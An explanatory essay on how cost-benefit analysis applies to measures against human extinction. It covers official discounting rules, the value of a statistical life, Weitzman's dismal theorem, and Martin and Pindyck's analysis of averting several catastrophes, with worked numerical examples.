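# Cost-benefit analysis of measures against human extinction: where it applies and where it does not

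## What does a cost-benefit analysis do, and which measures against extinction are at issue?

Cost-benefit analysis is a method of judging a policy by adding up, in money, everything people would gain and lose from it. The French engineer Jules Dupuit worked out the central idea in the 1840s for roads and bridges, and the United States Congress wrote a version of it into flood-control law in the 1930s. Governments now apply it to motorways, vaccines and pollution limits.

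Some researchers have applied cost-benefit analysis to measures that would make human extinction less likely, such as telescope surveys for asteroids, preparations for pandemics and research into AI safety. Each of these costs money and lowers the probability of disaster. Disarmament fits that description less easily, since a country that scraps weapons may save money. A promise between rivals not to rush out a dangerous technology also fits it less easily. Michael Wulfsohn pointed to this difference in *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. He claimed that the method applies "more readily" to measures that consist of spending.

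### The steps

A recent official account of cost-benefit analysis is HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the manual that British departments must follow when they propose significant public spending. The analyst begins with a baseline, which is what would happen if nobody took the measure. The Treasury calls this "business as usual". It includes whatever people and public bodies would do anyway, and a danger may grow or shrink without any new policy. An analyst who makes the baseline too bleak will make almost any intervention look good.

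The analyst then lists the effects, measured against that baseline. The list includes costs that never appear in a public budget, such as noise or lost trade, and counts savings as negative costs. It excludes money already spent because no decision can recover it. Taxes and fines cancel out because the payer's loss is the recipient's gain.

The analyst must also decide whose gains and losses count. HM Treasury counts those of United Kingdom residents, with an exception for foreign aid. This rule works for a bypass, but if it were applied strictly to a defence against asteroids, it would leave out more than 99% of the people whom the defence protects.

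Then the analyst puts prices on the effects, using market prices where they exist and are not badly distorted. Elsewhere the analyst estimates people's willingness to pay, the most they would give up to obtain a benefit. These estimates come from people's behaviour, such as how much more they pay for houses near a park, or, less reliably, from surveys. For risks to life, the analyst uses the value of a statistical life, which scales up what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. The analyst describes effects that cannot be priced in words or in other units beside the money total.

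Costs and benefits also arrive in different years, so the analyst reduces the later ones by a yearly discount rate. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets the British rate at 3.5% after inflation for the first 30 years. This combines 0.5% for plain impatience, 1% for catastrophic risk, and 2% because people in future will probably be richer and benefit less from an extra pound. A benefit of £1,000 five years away therefore counts as £842 today. Effects on health and life get a lower rate of 1.5%, because an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. Both rates fall further after year 30.

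The last step is addition. If B and C stand for the benefits and costs in year t, r for the discount rate and T for the final year, then

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed from t = 0 to t = T

where NPV is the net present value. When an outcome is uncertain, the analyst can enter its expected value, that is, each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. This last feature is what lets the method handle measures whose only product is a lower chance of something terrible.

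### A flood wall

Suppose a town has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would kill 20 people and do £40m of damage. A wall would stop it completely. The wall costs £12m to build and £0.2m a year to maintain, and it lasts 60 years. On average it avoids £0.4m of damage and 0.2 deaths a year. If officials value each expected death avoided at £2m (a figure chosen only for illustration), the deaths add another £0.4m a year. With the British discount rates the sum looks like this:

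| Item | Each year | Discount factors, added over 60 years | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage avoided | £0.4m | 25.38 | £10.2m |
| Deaths avoided | £0.4m | 39.86 | £15.9m |
| Upkeep | −£0.2m | 25.38 | −£5.1m |
| Construction, in year 0 | | 1.00 | −£12.0m |
| **Net present value** | | | **£9.0m** |

The wall passes, but without the lives saved its costs would exceed its benefits by £6.9m, so the result depends on the value placed on each death avoided. The analyst can also calculate the value at which the wall's benefits equal its costs, which is about £870,000 per death avoided. Economists call this a break-even analysis. It is useful when nobody trusts the figure for one of the inputs but most people would agree that the true figure is well above or below the break-even value.

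Unlike cost-benefit analysis, cost-effectiveness analysis leaves the main benefit in its own units instead of converting it to money. The analyst then divides the cost by that benefit. The wall costs £17.1m in present value and should prevent 12 deaths over its life, so it costs about £1.4m for each death avoided. An analyst can use that ratio to compare the wall with a new siren system, but would have to put a money value on the deaths avoided to judge whether either is worth having. HM Treasury prescribes cost-effectiveness analysis where the benefits can't be valued in money, and gives defence as its example. Peace and security are plainly worth something, but officials can rarely say how much a given purchase adds to either.

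### Winners, losers and small changes

Most projects leave someone worse off. For example, a riverside hotel might lose £1m of trade because its guests would look out on a concrete wall. The analyst subtracts the £1m, and the total for the wall is still positive. A positive total means that the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. This is the compensation test, or the Kaldor–Hicks test, after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed it in 1939.

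Nobody has to make the payment. The test would be nearly useless if they did, since hardly any public project compensates everyone it hurts, but the hotel owner still has a fair complaint. Using money as the measure is also a problem, because rich people can offer more for what they want. HM Treasury partly corrects for this with weights. To calculate a group's weight, the analyst divides the national median income by the group's median income and raises the result to the power 1.3. A pound that goes to a group on half the national median income then counts as about £2.46. Officials must also show the unweighted figures.

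A deeper restriction is that cost-benefit analysis relies on a project's effects being small. Today's prices reflect what people would pay for a little more or less of something while the rest of their lives stays much the same. Those prices remain a fair guide for a flood wall, which leaves national income, wages and the growth rate unchanged, but a nuclear war would change all three. The British rules assume small effects in several places. HM Treasury tells analysts to ignore effects on national output when they compare options, because it considers most proposals too small to have a perceptible one. Its price for deaths avoided applies to small changes in risk. Its discount rate assumes that consumption per person will grow by 2% a year whether or not the project goes ahead.

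In *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, the IFoA, the professional body for British actuaries, asked whether tools designed for incremental decisions are good enough for projects meant to change society fundamentally, such as the move to net zero emissions. The concern is stronger when the end of society is at stake.

### The official rules

In the United States, the rules come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its Circular A-4 covers the analysis of regulations, and its Circular A-94 covers federal programmes. OMB replaced the September 2003 version of Circular A-4 in November 2023, then rescinded the new version and reinstated the old one in February 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. OMB's director also revoked the 2023 edition of Circular A-94 and reinstated the October 1992 text in Vought (2025), *Rescission and Reinstatement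 of Circular No. A-94*.

For dangers that may be far off, the most important part of this is the discount rate. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the 2003 circular advised agencies to use two rates, 3% and 7%, while the 2023 revision had a single default of 2% that declined for very distant effects. A benefit of $1m a century from now is worth about $138,000 today at a constant 2%, $52,000 at 3% and a little over $1,000 at 7%. The rate changes the result even for the flood wall. If one rate is used for everything, the wall's benefits exceed its costs by £4.6m at 3% but fall short by £3.6m at 7%. The 2023 revision had also explained when agencies could count the effects of their rules on the rest of the world, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law noted, and that explanation was withdrawn with the revision.

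The United Kingdom's current rules, set out in the February 2026 Green Book, contain relatively little on catastrophes. HM Treasury tells analysts to consider "tail risks", which are rare outcomes with extreme costs, such as pandemics, and warns that the usual ranges around a central estimate often miss them. If a project has important effects beyond 60 years, analysts must agree a suitable appraisal period with the Treasury.

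Catastrophe appears most explicitly in the discount rate, which includes 1% that HM Treasury allows for disasters and other shocks "not directly connected to the appraisal". The Treasury means something much milder than a 1% yearly chance of extinction, which would give humanity about a 37% chance of lasting a century. The figure also includes a small premium for benefits that rise and fall with the economy. HM Treasury explains elsewhere that the higher this allowance, the more a society should consume in the near term. That is sensible when appraising a railway, which a disaster might wreck before it has paid for itself. The allowance is harder to apply to a measure against the disaster itself, because the analyst can no longer treat the danger as fixed.

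The economists Freeman and Groom (2026), whom the Treasury commissioned to review the rate, propose a different treatment in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. They recommend 3% for ordinary projects and 1.5% for what they call social insurance, meaning measures that bring the most benefit when society is doing worst, such as pandemic preparedness. They reason that an investment is particularly valuable in a future where people are much poorer, so even an unlikely disaster should weigh heavily in the calculation. On their schedule, a benefit of £1m in 50 years' time counts as about £251,000 for an ordinary project and £524,000 for social insurance. For the very largest projects, and for effects more than 125 years away, they recommend that analysts model people's welfare directly instead of relying on a standard table of rates.

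This is independent advice, not Treasury policy. The American radio station WDEZ reported that the Treasury has said it will cut the standard rate to 3%, with full details due at the Budget on 28 October 2026.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Extinction risk is the probability that all humans die within a stated period, such as before 2100. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not it causes extinction, and definitions differ on how large that share must be. In a table that AI Impacts reproduces from a 2010 report on planetary defence, an asteroid one kilometre across is a "possible global catastrophe" and strikes about once in 700,000 years. An asteroid ten kilometres across, which would probably kill everyone, strikes about once in 100 million years, less than a hundredth as often. The same telescopes are used to look for asteroids of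 both sizes.

Writers also use "existential" disaster for a broader category that includes both extinction and futures where people survive but permanently lose their long-term prospects. Wulfsohn limited his analysis to extinction. He cites typical estimates of 10–20% for an existential disaster before 2100 and, from an earlier survey, 19% for extinction alone. He calls these numbers highly subjective, and the estimate for extinction alone being near the top of the range for the broader category also suggests how uncertain they are.

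### Wulfsohn's distinction

Wulfsohn estimated that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points costs between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. He was ultimately interested in artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but he had no cost figures for that, so he used figures for asteroid defence and climate policy. He mentioned the distinction in his warnings about applying the cost estimated for one danger to another.

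AI Impacts observes that some measures are not costly at all "from the perspective of society as a whole". Successful nuclear disarmament, for example, both lowers the risk of nuclear war and reduces spending on weapons. Part of the risk from superintelligence may be similar, because developers could lower it by agreeing to refrain from certain activities, above all racing to be first whether or not their safety precautions are adequate. Spending on researching and building safety mechanisms can reduce another part of the risk, and Wulfsohn thinks cost-benefit analysis applies more readily to this kind of effort.

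He does not say why. The most likely reason is that he was looking for a price per unit of risk removed, and a measure that leaves society with more money has no such price in the ordinary sense. This fits his general case for the method, which is that it gives decision makers a money figure for how much spending a reduction in risk would justify. He thinks rough estimates will do, since the benefits may exceed the costs by many orders of magnitude. He attempts no calculation for disarmament or for an agreement not to race. He also does not discuss the decision to abstain from a dangerous experiment, which may require no spending but would give up whatever the experiment would have yielded. His claim is only comparative, and he does not say that the method fails for these other kinds of measures.

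## Can the survival of everyone be valued in money?

Whether the flood wall was worth building depended on the price put on each death avoided, and that price matters far more when everyone might die. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shows how small payments add up to it. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die that year, and together they would pay $10m, which is called the value of a statistical life. Each person would pay only $100 for a small reduction in risk, so we can't infer from the $10m what any of them would pay to escape certain death.

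### Wages, smoke detectors and surveys

Much of the evidence comes from wages. If workers who face an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year earn $1,410 more than similar workers in safer jobs, they are accepting the risk for $14.1m per expected death. The comparison is difficult because dangerous jobs often have other drawbacks and some workers don't know what risks they run. Economists also study what people spend on smoke detectors and car safety options. Surveys can cover any risk, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. The EPA's standing estimate draws on 26 studies, of which 21 are about wages and five are surveys.

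The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) values each death avoided in 2026 at $14.1m, with a low estimate of $6.6m and a high one of $21.5m (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2m for analyses in 2025 prices, up from $9.1m for 2012. Inflation and rising incomes explain the increase.

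Officials can also decline to use any price. *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (KIOS, January 2026) reported that the EPA had stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. The agency still describes those benefits and still counts industry's costs in dollars, but the law professor Richard Revesz warned that officials find unpriced benefits easier to ignore. Estimates of extinction risk are much more uncertain than estimates of the harm from fine particles, so an agency that followed the same rule would not price a reduction in that risk.

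### From one person to eight billion

To value a measure that protects a whole population, the analyst multiplies three numbers:

benefit = reduction in probability of death × number of people × value of a statistical life

A reduction in extinction risk of 0.01 percentage points, the unit that Wulfsohn used, avoids 820,000 deaths on average among the 8.2 billion people alive. At $14.1m per death avoided, the benefit is $11.6 trillion.

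That sum applies an American price to the whole world. The EPA recommends one figure for everyone its rules affect, whatever their income, and there is an obvious moral case for doing the same across borders. But most people could not pay close to the American amount. World income per person is about $13,100 a year, so paying $1,410 to reduce the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 would take more than a tenth of it. With an illustrative world average of $3m per life, the benefit falls to $2.5 trillion.

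The method runs into trouble when each person's risk changes a lot, not when many people are at risk. Here each person's risk falls by 1 in 10,000. *Valuing COVID Mortality Risks*, from Harvard's Center for Health Decision Science, gives that same reduction as an example of the small changes behind the official figure. If extinction were certain and a measure would prevent it, the same multiplication at $14.1m per person would give about $116,000 trillion, or roughly a thousand years of world output. People couldn't pay that much, so the figure can't represent what they are willing to pay.

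James Hammitt, whose work with Lisa Robinson underlies the HHS estimates, raised this problem during the pandemic in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*. At $10m per life, preventing 100,000 deaths from COVID-19 is worth $1 trillion. He pointed out that in the standard model people pay less per unit of risk as the reduction grows, so using a fixed value per life overstates the benefit. The error stays small as long as the payment is a small part of a person's wealth.

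### Paying for safety and accepting danger

The standard model can show how far the two diverge. Imagine a person who has $2m to spend over the rest of their life and no wish to leave any of it behind. More money makes their life better, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. They weigh the quality of their life by the chance of being alive to enjoy it. On one simple curve of this kind, where V is the value of a statistical life, w is the person's wealth and r is the risk,

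most they would pay to remove the risk = w × [1 − (1 − r)^(V/w)]

least they would accept to bear it = w × [(1 − r)^(−V/w) − 1]

With V at $14.1m, the results are:

| Risk of death | Simple multiplication | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,410 | $1,410 | $1,410 |
| 1 in 100 | $141,000 | $137,000 | $147,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.41m | $1.05m | $2.20m |
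| 1 in 2 | $7.05m | $1.98m | $263m |
| Certain | $14.1m | $2.00m | No sum is enough |

The payment can never exceed $2m, because that is all the person has, but the compensation has no upper limit. On this curve, the compensation becomes infinite only when death is certain. But if more money no longer improves a life at all beyond some point, no amount would compensate for some risks short of certain death.

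The choice between the two measures hardly matters for small risks, but it can determine the result of the analysis for large ones. Which measure is appropriate depends on what people are entitled to. With a telescope survey, the public pays for more safety, whereas a dangerous experiment exposes them to a new risk. If they have a right not to be exposed to it, the analyst should use the compensation they would demand. Richard Posner, an American judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to such an experiment in 2004.

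Extinction also undermines the Kaldor–Hicks compensation test. The family of someone killed in an ordinary accident can at least receive money, but after an extinction no one would be left to pay or be paid. Any compensation would have to come beforehand, as a fee for bearing the risk, and people could enjoy it only if the disaster did not happen.

The official figure may also be too low for this purpose. The EPA notes that many studies have found people will pay more to reduce a risk when doing so also protects others. Someone who buys a smoke detector is paying to protect one household, whereas preventing extinction would protect everyone they know and any heirs they might have saved money for.

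### Whose survival?

The United States has roughly 340 million people. If an analyst counts only them, the same 0.01 percentage points are worth about $480 billion, compared with $11.6 trillion for everyone alive at the same price. A government that counts only its own residents may still find the measure worth buying, but it will turn down others that are well worth their cost to the world.

Counting future people changes the result much more. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have estimated the expected number of future lives at around 10²⁴. With that number and $14.1m per life, spending a trillion dollars would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by one part in 14 billion billion.

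In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that this kind of argument would require governments to impose extreme costs on people today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They add that many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed.

It makes sense to ask what staying alive would be worth to a child born in 2100. But if humanity dies out in 2090, that child never exists and has no willingness to pay. To count this loss at $14.1m, an analyst must hold that creating a good life is worth as much as preserving one. That is an ethical view, so no study of wages can support it.

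### People living in a hundred years

Even analysts who count future people usually discount the value of their lives. The table gives the present value of one death avoided in 2126. HHS assumes that the value of a statistical life will grow by 1.117% a year as earnings rise. One column includes that growth, extended here to a full century.

| Discount rate | Value per life stays at $14.1m | Value per life grows by 1.117% a year | Lives in 2126 that count as much as one today, if the value does not grow |
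|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $14.1m | $42.8m | 1 |
| 2% | $1.95m | $5.9m | 7 |
| 7% | $16,000 | $49,000 | 868 |

Suppose that 8.4 billion people are alive in 2126, and that the value per life does not grow. At an annual discount rate of 2%, they count the same as 1.2 billion people today, and at 7%, the same as 9.7 million. The legal scholars Sunstein and Rowell cite the economist Martin Weitzman's remark that any reasonable rate gives no weight to events a few centuries away. At 2%, about 20,000 lives in 500 years count the same as one life today.

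There is still a serious argument for discounting lives. Viscusi argues in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* that refusing to discount, or using a specially low rate for future generations, leads to inconsistencies. In the best-known example, money earns interest but lives keep their full value, so a government can always save more people by investing its budget for another year, and it never saves anyone. But this assumes that the people will still be there to save, and a fund for preventing extinction is useless if extinction happens before the money is spent.

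Much of the disagreement disappears if the analyst distinguishes money from welfare. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that an analyst can give everyone's welfare equal weight, whenever they live, and still discount money to allow for rising incomes. For future lives to keep their full weight, the dollar value per life has to grow at the discount rate. HHS raises that value by 1.117% a year but uses discount rates of 3% and 7%, so a life counts for less the further in the future it is.

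### Would humanity recover from a lesser catastrophe?

Alexandrie and Eden wrote their paper to test a well-known argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. He argued that if all generations count, the gap between the second and third is larger than the gap between the first and second, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would prevent every later generation. Many writers have concluded from this that money for reducing risk should go first to preventing extinction.

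The two economists grant that future lives matter and that there may be a vast number of them. They question whether the population would in fact recover. Their framework starts with governments that care about people now alive and spend on each danger until the last dollar does equal good everywhere. Governments will have done less about a danger that would kill half of humanity than about one that would kill everyone, so an extra dollar reduces its probability by twice as much. The value of that dollar to someone who cares about all generations is therefore proportional to

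share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

For extinction, the ratio is 1. If the population recovers after a disaster that kills half of humanity, the ratio for that disaster is close to zero, and extinction deserves priority. If the population stays at half its former path forever, the ratio is also 1, and the two deserve equal priority.

A disaster's long-run effect on population depends on how many children the survivors have. In the model associated with Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each and can afford more children, so the population recovers. If social norms fix family size instead, nothing pushes the population back up. In a model by the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, survivors are richer, which favours having children, but they also earn higher wages, which makes time spent raising children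 more expensive. With standard parameter values, Alexandrie and Eden found that losses above 13% of the population grow larger in the long run. The ratio of long-run loss to initial loss peaks for a disaster that kills about 35%, though they warn against reading much into this.

A more robust result concerns disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion. If a war kills half of humanity and wrecks half of its factories and homes, each survivor has as much capital to work with as before. Wages and the economic reasons for having children stay the same, so the population remains 50% lower.

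The same reasoning works in reverse for a measure that adds people and capital together. Alexandrie and Eden take a charity's estimate that bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000, and add $40,000 of new capital to match the extra person. At $45,000 per life, $100 saves 0.0022 of a life and permanently enlarges the population proportionately. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, that adds 275 billion lives, compared with Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 200 million for $100 spent on biosecurity.

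Alexandrie and Eden do not ask anyone to take this number literally. It holds only if parents keep making decisions as the Barro–Becker model describes for as long as humanity lasts, while extinction is permanent whatever parents would have decided. The Malthusian model, which fits modern families badly, could also become relevant again if resources someday limit the population. Still, the paper shows that Parfit's ranking depends on a forecast about birth rates. This does not weaken the ordinary case for prevention, since Alexandrie and Eden accept that many measures against global catastrophes are likely to pass a standard cost-benefit test.

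### How much future is at stake?

Alexandrie and Eden accept the astronomical number of future lives for the sake of argument. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes it because of the risks that remain after a measure has worked. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it will survive four more centuries on average. Halving the risk in this century alone raises that average to four and a half. If the risk is only 1% a century, the average is 99 more centuries, and halving this century's risk raises it to 99 and a half, which is also a gain of half a century.

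So a high estimate of the danger does not by itself make prevention astronomically valuable. If the danger stays high, the future is short, and a measure that protects one century adds little beyond that century. Values like 10²⁴ require the assumption that the risk will soon become tiny and stay tiny. This may happen, for example if people settle other planets or learn to control the technologies that threaten them, but the assumption needs its own argument.

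Three economists in Taiwan found the same effect when they estimated the benefit of halving all non-natural extinction risks from 2026 to 2125. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), published in the journal *Risks*, covers annual risks from about 0.07% to 1.5%, which they derived from experts' guesses. Halving the risk for a century adds 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival, or 296 billion to 412 billion years of life if the population stays at 8.4 billion. The economists were surprised that looking 1.6 million years ahead instead of 10,000 made little difference. Thorstad's arithmetic explains why. Even at the lowest risk, 0.07% a year, humanity lasts about 1,400 years on average, so the years after the first 10,000 add almost nothing to the estimate.

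The money values are less reliable. The economists value a year of life at world income per person, which they put at $13,138, but their text gives two incompatible totals, $1,315–1,831 trillion and $3,582–4,988 trillion. Multiplying their life-years by $13,138 gives about $3,900–5,400 trillion. By comparison, HHS values a year of American life at $611,000 when it discounts at 3%.

The model also does not work with ordinary discounting. At any rate above 0.0001% a year, some of the benefits turn negative, as if making extinction less likely did harm. The economists attribute this partly to having considered only futures in which humanity dies out within 1.6 million years. They also do not estimate costs or name a particular measure, so their result is at most the benefit side of a cost-benefit analysis.

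### If only people now alive count

The basic case for spending does not depend on these disputes about the far future. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more about catastrophic risks even if future generations do not matter at all. At the illustrative $3m per life, and counting only people alive today, a $100 billion worldwide programme breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 1 in 250,000. The discount rate also matters less, because the benefits arrive within living people's lifetimes. Avoiding a death ten years from now keeps 82% of its value at a 2% discount rate and 51% at 7%.

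Extinction has no special status in an analysis that counts only people alive today. A catastrophe that killed 99% of them would take about 8.1 billion lives, and extinction would take only 82 million more. The analyst should therefore give the lesser disaster nearly as much weight as extinction, and more weight overall if it is more likely.

Suppose a refuge would keep 10,000 people alive through a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening. It would save 100 lives on average, worth $1.4 billion at the HHS figure. This value is the same whether those 10,000 people are a tiny fraction of the survivors or the only ones. Shulman and Thornley would let governments pay more than that for a refuge, but only as much as people today are willing to pay for the sake of humanity's future.

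## When does cost-benefit analysis fail for catastrophes?

Every calculation so far has multiplied a change in probability by a loss. The product is meaningful only if the loss is finite and someone can estimate the change in probability. The product must also stay roughly the same whatever governments do about other dangers. Economists have found that each of these assumptions fails for some catastrophes.

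### A loss with no finite average

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) started from 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. He added a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils and estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain", and they now look high, since the United Nations' climate panel judged in 2021 that a doubling would very likely bring between 2°C and 5°C. His argument concerns what happens to an average when nobody knows how bad the worst cases might be, so it doesn't depend on these numbers.

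Weitzman asked how much people today would give up to provide one extra dollar, for certain, to people in the distant future. That depends on how poor those people will be. In the usual model, an extra dollar is worth C^(−η) to someone whose consumption is C times today's level. The number η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the income. Write y for the natural logarithm of C, and f(y) for the probability density of each outcome. Leaving out impatience,

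value of a sure future dollar = ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

As people get poorer, y falls towards minus infinity and the first term grows exponentially. The total is finite only if the probabilities shrink faster than the first term grows, which they do if y follows a normal distribution with a known spread.

But analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data, so they must average over every spread consistent with the data. Some of those spreads are wide, and the averaging turns the bell curve into Student's t distribution. Far from the center, its probabilities shrink only as a power of y, such as 1/y¹⁰. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the integral is infinite. More observations raise the power, but no finite number of them makes the integral finite. Distributions whose extremes become unlikely this slowly have "fat tails", and Weitzman's result became known as the dismal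 theorem.

If the loss from a catastrophe is treated as infinite, cost-benefit analysis cannot compare measures that reduce its probability. The expected loss is infinite at any probability above zero, so halving the risk appears no better than reducing it by a thousandth.

The example in the table assumes that income per person most likely stays at today's world average of about $13,100, that η is 2, and that the logarithm of future income has a spread of 1. The analyst knows that spread in one column, and in the other has estimated it from ten observations with no earlier opinion about it. Each row has an income floor and counts any income below it as equal to the floor.

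| Lowest yearly income that the analyst allows | Value of a sure future dollar, spread known | Value of a sure future dollar, spread estimated |
|---|---|---|
| $1,770 | $4.90 | $6.20 |
| $88 | $7.40 | $40 |
| 59 cents | $7.40 | $2,500 |
| No floor | $7.40 | Infinite |

The floor determines the answer when the spread is estimated, but soon stops mattering when the spread is known. More than half of the $2,500 comes from futures in which income would fall below 59 cents a year, which have a combined probability of about 1 in 360,000. An analyst who simulated 10,000 possible futures would almost certainly not draw any of these. This is why Weitzman distrusted climate studies that claimed to have dealt with risk by running many simulations.

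### What a cap on losses does

Nordhaus, an economist who built one of the best-known models of climate policy, replied (2010) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. The condition on risk aversion is hard to defend. It requires an extra dollar to become infinitely valuable as income approaches zero, so a person would give up nearly everything to remove any chance of being left with nothing. Real people accept small risks of death for minor benefits, such as when they cross a road to save a few minutes. The largest terms in the integral also come from incomes too low for anyone to survive on.

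In a 2011 article, Robert Pindyck explicitly limited how valuable an extra dollar can become. With such a limit, the expected value is finite even with fat tails. He added that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. If the limit is low enough, the most extreme outcomes count for little more than very bad ones, so the probability of the very bad ones matters more.

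John Horowitz and Andreas Lange objected in 2014 to the way people had read the theorem. Only the first dollar certain to be available in the future has infinite value, and a policy involves many dollars. Suppose someone expects the same income next year as this year, apart from a 1% chance of having nothing. With η at 2, the first dollar they save is infinitely valuable, because in the bad case it would be their only one. The next dollar is worth much less. If savings keep their value, the best plan is to save about 13% of this year's income. With a one-in-a-million chance of having nothing, it is about 0.6%. So the first dollar can be infinitely valuable while the best budget is finite and modest. This answer works for impoverishment but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to spend the savings.

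Weitzman had himself proposed a cap. To make the loss finite, he used a price like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole, which he described as "presumably very big". He replied to Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009), and later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to his particular mathematics (Weitzman 2011). The replies do not refute the basic idea, because although a cap always produces a finite answer, with fat tails that answer may depend mostly on where the analyst put the cap.

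No catastrophe can kill more people than are alive, so the loss from human extinction is bounded if an analyst counts only people now alive, and the dismal theorem does not apply. If the analyst also counts future people, the bound depends on how many there might be, and estimates of that number differ enormously.

### Measures that pass separately and fail together

Even when the loss from a catastrophe is finite, testing each measure separately does not determine which ones to take. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that several measures can each pass a cost-benefit test even though taking all of them would be a mistake.

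In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each would halve consumption. People can avert either one by giving up 35% of their consumption, both today and at that date. η is again 2, so welfare is minus the sum of 1/consumption today and 1/consumption at that date, with today's level set at 1.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
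|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each measure passes a cost-benefit test on its own. People would give up 40% of their consumption to avert one catastrophe while the other still threatened them, and averting it costs only 35%. But after averting one, they would pay only 33% of what remains to avert the other, so the second measure fails the test even though its cost and the danger it removes haven't changed. They would pay less because they have less to give up and no longer face the poorer future in which each dollar would matter more.

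The example also shows that one danger makes precautions against others more valuable. If the second catastrophe had not been possible, averting the first would have been worth only 33% and would not have justified its cost.

Martin and Pindyck extended this to any number of catastrophes that strike at random, may recur, and permanently lower consumption. For each one, let w be the largest share of consumption that people would give up for ever to avert it, and τ the share that averting it would actually cost. They convert both into units of welfare:

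B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The best set of measures is the one that makes V as large as possible, where

V = (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

When measures against several catastrophes are combined, their benefits add but their costs multiply. Halving the yearly probability of a catastrophe gives half of B, the benefit of preventing it entirely, so the rule also covers measures that only make a catastrophe less likely.

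Their example with three catastrophes shows that starting with the worst danger can be misleading. Averting the first catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it. Averting either the second or the third is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. With η at 2, B is 1 and K is 0.5 for the first, while B is 0.6 and K is 0.25 for each of the others.

| Catastrophes averted | 1 + sum of Bs | Product of (1 + K)s | V |
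|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First only | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Second only | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| First and second | 2.6 | 1.88 | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 2.2 | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| All three | 3.2 | 2.34 | 1.37 |

A government that could afford only one measure should choose the first, but if it can combine measures, it should choose the other two and accept the first danger. The analyst therefore has to compare every combination of measures, and with seven catastrophes there are 128.

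### Measures that cost nothing

Martin and Pindyck's examples all have positive costs, but their rule extends easily to measures that are free or save money. If a measure is free, τ and K are both zero. Adding it to any set raises the numerator of V without changing the denominator, so it always belongs in the best set. If it saves money, K is negative, so the denominator shrinks and V rises further.

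A free measure can still change the verdict on the others. An additional measure is worth its cost only if

B ÷ K > 1 + the sum of the Bs already obtained

Removing any danger raises that hurdle, whether or not the removal costs anything. If the last example included a fourth measure that had a B of 1 and returned 2% of consumption, the best plan would combine it with either the second measure or the third, for a V of 2.12. Combining the second, third and fourth measures would give only 2.09, so one of the two spending programmes in the previous best set would no longer be worth paying for. An analyst who left out the fourth measure because it had no budget would recommend too much spending.

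### How large is the mistake?

For most real proposals, the effect is small. A programme of $1 billion a year takes about a thousandth of 1% of world income, and a few of these do not make anyone noticeably poorer. But many modest costs can add up. Suppose there is a long list of catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Martin and Pindyck's rule is then to avert 17 of them when η is 2, but only six when η is 4.

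They also applied the rule to seven real dangers, using numbers they call rough. With risk aversion (η) at 2, people should avert a major virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With η at 4, people should also avert the climate catastrophe, because higher risk aversion gives more weight to rare, severe losses, but should no longer avert bioterrorism or storms.

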